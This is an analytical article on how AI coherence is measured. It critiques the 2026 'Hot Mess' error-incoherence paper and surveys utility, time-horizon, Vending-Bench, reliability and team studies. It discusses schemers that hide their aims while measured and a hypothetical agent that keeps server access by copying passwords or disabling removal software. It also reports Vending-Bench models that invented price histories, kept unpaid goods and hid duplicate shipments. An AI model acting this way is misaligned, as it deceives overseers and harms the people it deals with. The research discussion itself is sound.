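The paperclip machine has to be coherent in the sense that it pursues one aim throughout a very long job. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from differences between its runs, is only loosely related to this kind of coherence. A model can pursue one aim even though its runs differ, and it can make the same mistake in every run without having an aim. Low error-incoherence could still reveal a wrong goal on the right tests, but most of the 2026 tests were not designed in a way that would show this.

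### The case for the measure

The raters in the 2023 survey apparently disagreed about what coherence meant, so a measure with a fixed formula was a clear improvement. Two researchers who run the same model on the same questions should get about the same result, whatever they believe about AI risk, and they can compare models of any size from any company. Hägele and colleagues published their code and data, and they chose tasks with answer keys or unit tests so that they didn't need another language model to grade the answers.

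Sohl-Dickstein also expects scaling laws for bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Scaling laws have successfully predicted total error. They may not work as well for bias and variance separately, but thought experiments have no comparable record. If he is right, researchers could forecast how much of a future model's error will be variance, but they would still have to show that variance is related to goals.

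He also used the split between bias and variance to answer the objection that AI companies are already working hard to build coherent optimizers. He replied that their work reduces total error but puts no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides between the two. He expects smarter models to get better at reaching the outcomes their training rewards, and wants to know what their remaining failures will look like.

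### One word with two meanings

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (4 February 2026), RobertM mainly complains that the meaning of "incoherence" changes between the paper's definition and its conclusion. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, but in the conclusion they predict that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". That prediction is about what a system is trying to do, and it doesn't follow from the ratio without further argument.

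One commenter saw this as an example of a mistake that Drew McDermott described in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher builds something out of mathematics and software, names it after a familiar feature of human minds, experiments on it, and then announces discoveries about the human feature. The researcher first needs to show that the two are alike in the respects that matter. Here, that could mean deliberately training some models to have a stable wrong goal and checking that they score lower than models without one, which Hägele and colleagues don't report doing.

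One of the researchers accepted part of the complaint and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This researcher also listed two other notions of coherence that matter for alignment but the paper did not study. One is how few errors a model makes, and the other is "in-context error consistency", meaning whether the errors within a single transcript are highly correlated.

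A system's errors can be consistent within each run, as the second notion requires, and still differ between runs, which the paper counts as incoherence. Suppose a coding agent misreads an instruction at the start of a job and writes forty files that all rest on the misreading. In its next run it misreads the instruction differently, and again all forty files fit together. Consistency within a run matters at least as much to the risk argument, because a single run of a powerful enough system could do enormous damage.

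After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed their term to "error-incoherence", which makes it clearer that they are describing mistakes. But in their revised online summary, they still introduce incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective", and they still label the formula for variance divided by error simply "Incoherence".

The broader meaning has also reached people who work on policy. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an article in Tech Policy Press, summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that frontier AI systems "will fail unpredictably rather than through coherent misalignment". It predicts that this claim will enter governance discussions and calls for closer scrutiny of it. A legislator who reads that summary would probably not guess that much of the evidence concerns whether a model picks the same wrong option when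 it answers the same exam question again.

### Tiny errors and broken models

RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would put us in a much better position. He argued that any goal nobody had trained it to pursue would differ between copies and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to add up. He made an exception for a model whose makers had directly trained it towards a harmful goal.

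His reply does not account for failures that are rare but identical. Suppose a model fails a safety check in one of every 1,000 runs and does the same harmful thing each time it fails. Its variance is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and its squared bias is 0.001², or 0.000001. These are almost exactly RobertM's figures, and they give an error-incoherence of 0.999. The score would be the same if the model did something different in every bad run, because the check records only whether it failed.

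If a company runs this model a million times a day, about a thousand runs end in the harmful act. If the act is sending company secrets to one server, those runs all advance the same goal, even though the model behaves well the rest of the time.

Bias can be large even when variance makes up most of the error. If squared bias stays at 0.01 while variance grows from 0.01 to 0.09, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the model makes as much consistent error as before.

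Sohl-Dickstein agrees that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as fully coherent on this measure. RobertM thought the same was true of a rock. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a rock has no score until someone defines a training objective for it and a way to compare its results with that objective. David Johnston, a commenter who defended the paper, thought both examples were weak, because the researchers want to know about highly capable systems, and a measure can work for those systems even if it gives odd results for rocks.

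That defence is fair for rocks, but the comparisons across model sizes start with weak models, which can get low incoherence scores just because they fail the same way every time.

### Inability and wrong aims

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the sign of a wrong goal, but a model can also be consistently wrong because it isn't capable enough. RobertM raised this objection about the small models that imitate an optimizer. The smaller ones had more bias, but they clearly weren't pursuing another goal and only lacked the ability to follow the optimizer's path. RobertM called this a lack of ability rather than a lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause. He asked whether by "propensity" RobertM meant intention.

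The distinction can be drawn without mentioning intentions. Suppose two models audit a company's accounts, and both always understate its debts by $2 million, so they have the same bias and no variance. The first misses a loan because it misunderstands a footnote. The second was trained on ratings from clients who preferred low debt figures. If someone explains the footnote, the first model corrects its figure, but the second may well leave out something else. Help or greater ability tends to remove an error that comes from ignorance, but an error that comes from a wrong aim can persist despite both, and a smarter model may get better at making it.

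On an exam, then, bias that shrinks as models grow mostly shows that larger models know more. Johnston gave the optimizer experiment more weight. He thought the faster fall in bias was evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at optimizing, though he was unsure how strong that evidence was. The evidence is probably weak, because bias in that experiment only measures whether a model treats one side of the bowl differently from the other.

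Looking inside a model could help distinguish ignorance from a wrong aim when the two failures look identical from outside. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post, suggests using attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to its output. If a model has lost track of a safety instruction, the features that represent it should be strongly active where the instruction appears but have almost no influence on the later decision. If the model took the instruction into account and did the harmful thing anyway, the graph should show a connected chain from the instruction to the act.

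People who discuss the results often equate variance with mistakes and bias with misalignment, but a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. A commenter, Imran, asked whether the main finding about longer tasks was obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase with difficulty, so the share of error due to variance has to rise. However, bias also grew on GPQA questions with longer reasoning, and the share due to variance could have fallen.

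### Why the choice of tests matters

Hägele and colleagues divide bias itself into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec).

Bias(mesa) is how far the model's average behaviour is from its training objective. Bias(spec) is how far that objective is from the one the designers intended, so it measures reward misspecification. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, Bias(spec) would come to dominate the error, because greater capability reduces variance and Bias(mesa) but not Bias(spec).

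Suppose a garage wants a model to predict how long a repair will take, and the repair actually takes 100 minutes. One version of the training data has the correct times, while in the other the mechanics added three minutes to every job.

| Training target | Model | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | Weak | 101 | 1 | 16 | 0.94 |
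| 100 minutes | Strong | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 103 minutes | Weak | 104 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 103 minutes | Strong | 103 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The same gain in skill raises error-incoherence when the target is correct but lowers it when the target is padded. Researchers who test only well-specified tasks could therefore find that errors become less consistent as models improve, even if errors on badly specified tasks are becoming more consistent.

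A model can also learn a wrong goal from a good objective. Johnston's example is an agent that learned to travel to the right in a video game instead of going for a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so both goals led to the same behaviour and researchers could not tell from the agent's success that it had learned the wrong one. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run to the end without collecting it. Its error was then mostly bias, as Hägele and colleagues' framework predicts for a wrong goal.

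The measure can detect a wrong goal if the test makes right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Chemistry questions don't, because a model with the goal of gaining power can answer them as correctly as a model with no goals. Questions about self-preservation come closer, but the answers mostly show what a model writes about itself, and the researchers could not measure bias when models answered freely.

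Johnston still saw a link between variance and goals. Many people who expect a catastrophe think that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its makers intended. Such a model would usually fail consistently, because it could identify the best way to pursue its wrong goal and would rarely have a reason to do anything else. It could in theory pick a new goal at random each time, but then it might forget its previous goal and undo its own work, which would be hard to reconcile with great ability. Johnston concluded that a very powerful model with high variance and low bias would be evidence against this view. But he thought the paper provides only "extremely weak evidence" that future systems, when they fail, will tend to be confused rather than scheming.

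### Would a schemer show up as bias?

A model schemes when it deliberately hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. RobertM accused the researchers of basically assuming this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, writing that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it will consistently achieve a specific outcome that we don't want.

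He is right about what happens once the schemer acts. Until then, it has every reason to behave like a good model, so its only errors on a coding benchmark may be ordinary slips. Suppose an honest model and a schemer are equally skilled, and each passes every unit test 90 percent of the time. Both have an error-incoherence of 0.9, so we can't tell them apart by that score. RobertM made the same point about schemers, which "look 'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them".

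Johnston replied that evidence against stable wrong goals should make us think misaligned superintelligence less likely, with no exception for schemers. This is reasonable if the tested models were too weak to hide anything, because their mistakes would then show how their goals had developed. It is less convincing for the far more capable systems in the forecast, because a model that can scheme can also behave well on a benchmark.

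Scheming would show up as bias only if researchers put the model in situations where it believed it could act safely, and it acted in most of them. If it acts in only one run in a thousand, perhaps because it usually suspects a test, almost all of its measured error is variance, as in the harmful-act example above.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their revised summary. They replaced a point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about the limits of their framework, writing that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can confidently measure about "open-ended goals or hidden objectives".

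### Many routes to one end

A capable agent often varies its methods because it is determined to reach one goal. The essay *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022) compares a gust of wind that snaps a branch with a person who wants the branch broken. If the wind had blown at a slightly different angle, the branch might have survived. The person can pull on it, hang from it, wiggle it until it loosens, or find a saw. Even blindfolded, the person can find the tree by the sound of its leaves. The person's movements would vary a lot between attempts, but the branch would end up broken each time.

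The paperclip story depends on this kind of flexibility, because governments would try to stop the machine and it would have to find another way. Whether it counts as consistent depends on what researchers record. Imagine an agent that wants to keep its access to a company's server after its job ends. In a third of its runs it creates a spare account, in a third it copies a password, and in a third it disables the program that would remove its access. Researchers who check for each of these separately would find that each check passes in two thirds of the runs. For every check,

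Squared bias = (1/3)² = 1/9

Variance = 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9

so error-incoherence is 2/3. If they instead ask whether the agent kept its access, it fails the check every time and its error-incoherence is 0. The same runs look mostly inconsistent in one analysis and perfectly consistent in the other.

Hägele and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem because they usually score final answers and test results rather than the steps that led to them. But they can only score outcomes they thought of beforehand. If a model's real aim is something they didn't think of, its different ways of pursuing that aim may look like unrelated mistakes.

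Sometimes randomness is the best strategy. Another commenter pointed out that good players of many games deliberately mix their moves. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chose rock would lose to anyone who noticed, so it is safest to pick each move at random, a third of the time. If researchers scored this player's moves against a fixed target, the player would look highly inconsistent, although the strategy never changes. A model trying to get past human inspectors might vary its attempts for the same reason. The commenter also uses language models for creative writing, where too little variation is a serious fault.

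### Relative and absolute coherence

Even if researchers could identify an agent's goals, they would still have to decide what to compare its coherence with. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* proposed the terms "relative coherence" and "absolute coherence". Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can put together at all.

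The commenter used their own life as an example. As an infant, they had perhaps five possible actions and used them well to get food and sleep. As an adult, they can do vastly more, but they miss many opportunities and their projects don't fit together. Their relative coherence has fallen even though their absolute coherence has risen enormously. Learning can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Someone who memorizes a few theorems can solve new problems, but may not see how the theorems relate to the rest of mathematics.

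*Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* draws a similar distinction. We can measure coherence by counting down from a perfectly efficient agent, subtracting waste, missed opportunities and actions that work against each other, or by counting up from a rock, adding skills and the ways they combine. The economists who tested people's choices counted down, scoring people by how much of their budgets they wasted. The survey's raters may also have counted down when they judged how much of a hot mess an entity was.

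The two ways of counting can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a small firm does 90 of the 100 units of work that its staff could do with perfect coordination, and a large firm does 6,000 out of 10,000. The small firm is more coherent in the relative sense, at 90 percent against 60, but only the large one can take on a project that needs 5,000 units.

The risk argument depends on absolute coherence. A machine could waste 40 percent of its effort on internal conflicts and still carry out a plan that no human institution could match. The commenter gave the example of a young civilization of orcas, which would be much safer living next to nematodes (tiny worms) than next to humans, even if the worms were more coherent in the relative sense.

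Error-incoherence measures neither kind. It only divides up a model's errors, and does not measure how large a plan the model can carry out when it succeeds. Two models could both score 0.5 even if one can work reliably for ten minutes and the other for ten days.

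## What do other measures of coherence in language models show?

Error-incoherence covers only one sense of coherence in this debate, and researchers have measured several others. More capable models make choices that fit a utility function better, and they can finish longer tasks. But they are only slightly better than older models at getting the same result each time, and teams of them often sacrifice more of a safety goal than one model working alone.

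### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a single utility function, which is the strictest sense of coherence. Economists have tested people in much the same way. The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then showed each model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated each question with the events in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

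They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. They assumed that the utility of an event varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of preferring event x to event y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If a model's choices are inconsistent, no set of average utilities predicts them well.

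The predictions became steadily more accurate as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU. Contradictory cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. Expected utility theory requires an agent to value a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, and larger models came closer to doing this. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

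The hot mess hypothesis predicts the opposite trend. However, some of the improvement may just come from better reading comprehension. A small model that barely understands the questions will answer more or less at random, and random answers contain many cycles. Better comprehension would make its choices more orderly even if it had no goals.

The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers A reverses its choice whenever the researchers swap the two events, but averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between every pair of events. When the researchers check the predictions, they count only which event the model chose more often, so a preference of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1.

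*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenged the study's result that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle in every comparison. When they used a four-point scale with no middle, it again ranked some countries above others.

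This casts doubt on what the fitted utilities mean, although it doesn't show that GPT-4o's choices contradict one another, since treating every country equally is consistent. A shopper who has to choose between two identical tins might always take the one on the left. Those choices would be orderly, but they wouldn't show that the shopper cares about left-hand tins. Forced choices may similarly show how a model breaks ties rather than what it would work to bring about.

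Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in presentation affected the answers of five large models. Reversing the order of the options in a survey about values, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Their ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions when they had to give reasons first.

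A model's choices can therefore fit one utility function well in one questionnaire and a different function in another. Khan and colleagues tested the result about human lives on only one model and did not compare small models with large ones. Their work does not overturn the trend across the 23 models, but it weakens the case that a better fit means a more stable set of goals.

### Staying on a long task

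The best-known measurements of coherence in the engineers' sense come from METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs for the task. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

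P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a human expert takes, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes an eight-hour task 20 percent of the time. It succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of half an hour or less.

Horizons have grown quickly. In August 2025, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

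This growth shows that models can stay on track well enough to finish longer tasks, but it is less clear how much of it comes from greater coherence. METR tries to choose tasks whose parts depend on one another. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. But the horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent can also fail a long task because it lacks some piece of knowledge, without losing track of its aim.

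Time horizons are also an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

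Human times for the longest tasks are often estimates. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how this uncertainty affects the results. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The growth in horizons is therefore much better established than any particular model's horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks.

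METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A model can have poor judgement without being incoherent, since it can work steadily for days on a bad idea. But the results mean that the growth in coding horizons may not carry over to work whose success is hard to check.

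### A simulated year in business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model has to pursue one goal for much longer. It runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and tries to end with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and handle refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

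GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, at $15,515. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, which is good evidence that they stayed on task. But they were also good at finding cheap stock, so the balance measures business skill as well as coherence.

Andon Labs fits a trend line to the record-setting models on Vending-Bench and finds a gain of $822 a month. The line makes progress look smoother than it is because it leaves out new models that fall short of the record. For example, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The gap may be due to chance, since it is slightly smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs reports for Opus 5.

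These margins reflect differences between runs, and their size has no obvious connection with a model's rank. Among the top ten models on the September leaderboard, Opus 5 came second and had the widest margin, while GPT-5.6 Terra came tenth and had the narrowest, at $373. Five runs per model are too few to establish a trend, but a model that makes more money doesn't necessarily make it more predictably.

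Some of the models also misbehaved quite systematically. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under the models' instructions, only their final bank balance would count, so this conduct served the goal they had been given. Hägele and colleagues exclude this kind of coherent pursuit of a badly chosen goal from their forecast.

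### Getting the same result again

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues studied whether agents succeed or fail consistently when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each model did every task five times.

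If a model succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Rabanser and colleagues averaged it over all tasks and found that it was low in every model. Their overall reliability score, which also covers factors such as sensitivity to rephrased instructions, improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months but barely on GAIA. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

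A simpler possible explanation is that small models score higher on consistency just because they fail more reliably. Under the formula, a weak model that fails a task in all five runs scores 1, while a stronger model that solves it in two of the five scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one depends heavily on it. A model that succeeds in 90 percent of runs overall can't score below 0.64, however its failures are spread across tasks.

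Outcome consistency is closely related to error-incoherence, but the two can move in opposite directions. On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate, p. The table compares the two measures for a model with the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of success | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.9 |
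| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A model whose success rate improves from 50 to 99 percent becomes much more consistent when measured by outcome consistency and much less consistent when measured by error-incoherence. Both results are correct, because outcome consistency covers all the runs and error-incoherence covers only the failures. A company that wants to know whether an agent will do its job tomorrow needs outcome consistency, but finding out whether the remaining failures follow a pattern requires something closer to error-incoherence.

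The number of runs and the temperature settings also affect the results. With only five runs, a model that succeeds half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those models ran at their default settings. This may have made newer models look less consistent than older ones, although reasoning models still generally scored as more reliable.

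METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks near the limit of its ability, which take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, one in six of its failures would become successes on a rerun. Most of its failures would then be consistent, because they would come from tasks it always failed.

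### Teams of models

Sohl-Dickstein had suggested that good rules might make a group of models more coherent than a single one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models.

In their first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers measured how many cases each program caught.

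The single agent was one programmer. The team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight parts, and each programmer wrote one part and couldn't talk to the others. Every agent in a team was the same model, so differences in training can't explain why a team did worse than an agent working alone.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore found no clear trend with capability.

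The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. This figure may be too high, because the language model used to identify the behaviours in the transcripts was told beforehand how many patients the program had missed. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but this information could still have affected which behaviours it identified. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

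These results count against the idea that a group of models automatically pursues a goal more coherently than its members. But Srinivasan and colleagues measured which goal the teams sacrificed, which isn't quite the same as coherence, because a team that consistently put the budget before the patients would be coherent even though it was unsafe. The stronger evidence of incoherence is that the programmers often did their own parts while nobody checked the whole, so the result didn't reflect what the same model would have chosen alone. The researchers also picked both programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap on them, so gaps this large may not be typical.

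Better organization helped a great deal, most reliably when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams built from every model back into the single agents' range. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. These results support a narrower version of Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion, since the right rules made a team pursue a goal about as well as one agent. The experiments don't show that a team can be more coherent than a single agent.

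### Which kinds of coherence rise with capability?

More capable models are more coherent by two measures. Their answers fit a utility function better, at least within one questionnaire, and they are better at finishing long tasks. The evidence from long tasks is stronger, because an agent has to do the work and can't pass just by giving consistent answers. But in both cases, some of the improvement comes from understanding and skill that have little to do with how firmly a model pursues a goal.

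The gap between a team of models and a single agent does not clearly grow with capability. With a more capable model, the gap was larger on one task and smaller on another, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with models from other companies.

The evidence conflicts most over whether models get the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues found small gains at best, and Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on the task. Yet outcome consistency must rise as a model approaches a perfect score on a fixed set of tasks. Better models may still seem just as erratic to users, because users tend to give them harder work. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of 12-hour tasks, just as a model with a 2-hour horizon fails about half of 2-hour tasks.

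## Why might greater capability bring less coherence, or more?

Since the measurements conflict, people on both sides also argue from how AI systems work and how companies build them. Coherence here means how well all of a system's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals, except where the text refers to error-incoherence. The arguments for less coherence mostly concern what would happen if nobody corrected anything. The arguments for more coherence are stronger, but they mainly apply within a single task.

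### How rare are optimizers?

Sohl-Dickstein began from the idea that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. He called acting only to pursue one well-defined goal "an extremely strong constraint" on behaviour. He expected this constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent, and so more complex.

Hägele and colleagues put the idea in mathematical terms. A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next by a rule, such as a swinging pendulum. A language model is one too, since its state is the text so far and its rule adds another token. An optimizer is a dynamical system that keeps reducing a fixed loss, a number that measures the distance from a goal. The paper describes the optimizers of a fixed loss as "measure zero" in the space of all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero if a random choice has probability 0 of landing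 in it, even if the set has infinitely many members. For example, a random point in a square has probability 0 of landing exactly on the diagonal.

This is true of exact optimizers, but not of approximate ones. In an invented example, a system has two coordinates, x and y, which change at these rates:

Rate of x = −(ax + by)

Rate of y = −(cx + dy)

The system moves straight downhill on some fixed surface only if b equals c, and two numbers picked at random are never exactly equal. With 100 coordinates, 4,950 pairs of numbers would have to match. But if a and d are 1, b is 0.1 and c is −0.1, the system still gets closer to (0, 0) at every moment, along a slightly curved path, even though it isn't taking the steepest path down any surface. Small changes to the four numbers don't stop it from arriving, so systems like this are not measure zero, and a paperclip machine that took a slightly roundabout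 route would be no less dangerous.

Hägele and colleagues add that a model's possible states and actions multiply as it gains abilities. In their online summary, they say the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten numbers describe a system and each can take ten values, there are ten billion states, and the system needs a suitable move in every one. However, a single rule such as "step downhill" can supply all those moves, and the hand-written optimizer in their toy experiment followed that rule. The number of constraints would measure the difficulty only if a model had to learn the move for each state separately.

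RobertM thought the measure-zero claim was a vacuous attempt to define superintelligence out of existence, and left the refutation to Claude Opus 4.5. Its answer was that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, so the same argument would show that language models can't write coherent text. Developers use a training process that searches for useful behaviour instead of picking systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this answer "is correct, and is the point", because developers have to work hard for almost every property they want.

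With that concession, the argument shows only that coherence takes work to achieve, and AI companies are already doing that work. Hägele and colleagues say we shouldn't expect training a model to be an optimizer to be easier than training it to have other properties, such as the right goal. RobertM linked to an article that gives reasons to expect the opposite. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model the article describes becomes a perfect optimizer when its training loss reaches zero, but that such a model would also match its training goal perfectly. The article therefore doesn't settle which property training produces first, and neither does the measure-zero argument.

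Some people who expect misaligned AI argue similarly that wrong goals vastly outnumber right ones, so training will probably produce a wrong one. The same objection applies, because the outcome depends on which goals training tends to find.

The point about having more possible actions is more persuasive without the geometry. Suppose any two of an agent's projects have a 1 percent chance of conflicting. With 5 projects there are 10 pairs, and probably no conflicts. With 50 projects there are 1,225 pairs and about 12 conflicts. An agent that takes on more projects therefore has to get better at coordinating them to stay as coherent as it was.

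### How errors add up over a long task

Hägele and colleagues also argue that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, and that an agent often can't undo its actions in the real world. But errors become less consistent only if variance grows faster than squared bias, and an example with invented numbers shows that it may not.

An agent is supposed to stay on a straight line. Each step pushes it 0.01 to the right, the same in every run, and adds a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1. After T steps,

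Squared bias = (0.01 × T)² = 0.0001 × T²

Variance = 0.1² × T = 0.01 × T.

The random pushes are much larger than the consistent ones, but they partly cancel out, while the consistent ones all point the same way. Bias and variance are equal at 100 steps, and bias is larger after that.

If the agent removes a tenth of its deviation at each step, before the next pushes arrive, the squared bias levels off at (0.01 / 0.1)² = 0.01 and the variance at 0.01 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.05.

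| Steps | Squared bias, uncorrected | Variance, uncorrected | Error-incoherence, uncorrected | Error-incoherence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

With or without correction, error-incoherence falls as the task gets longer, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that it rises. Longer tasks increase variance's share of the error only if consistent errors do not add up. For example, if the agent starts 0.3 away from the line and is then pushed only at random, its squared bias stays at 0.09 while its variance grows, so its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 after one step to 0.92 after 100. Accumulating noise therefore can't explain the 2026 paper's main finding without a further assumption about bias.

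Some errors do add up in real agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes agents that make a small mistake early on, such as choosing the wrong column of a table, and then reuse the result as if it were correct. Their final output can be internally consistent and completely wrong. The agents also tend to fix the latest symptom without rechecking the assumption behind it. *World Model Science* (2026) compares the state of the world implied by an agent's behaviour with the true state, and finds that errors cluster in time, forming cascades that can grow larger on longer tasks.

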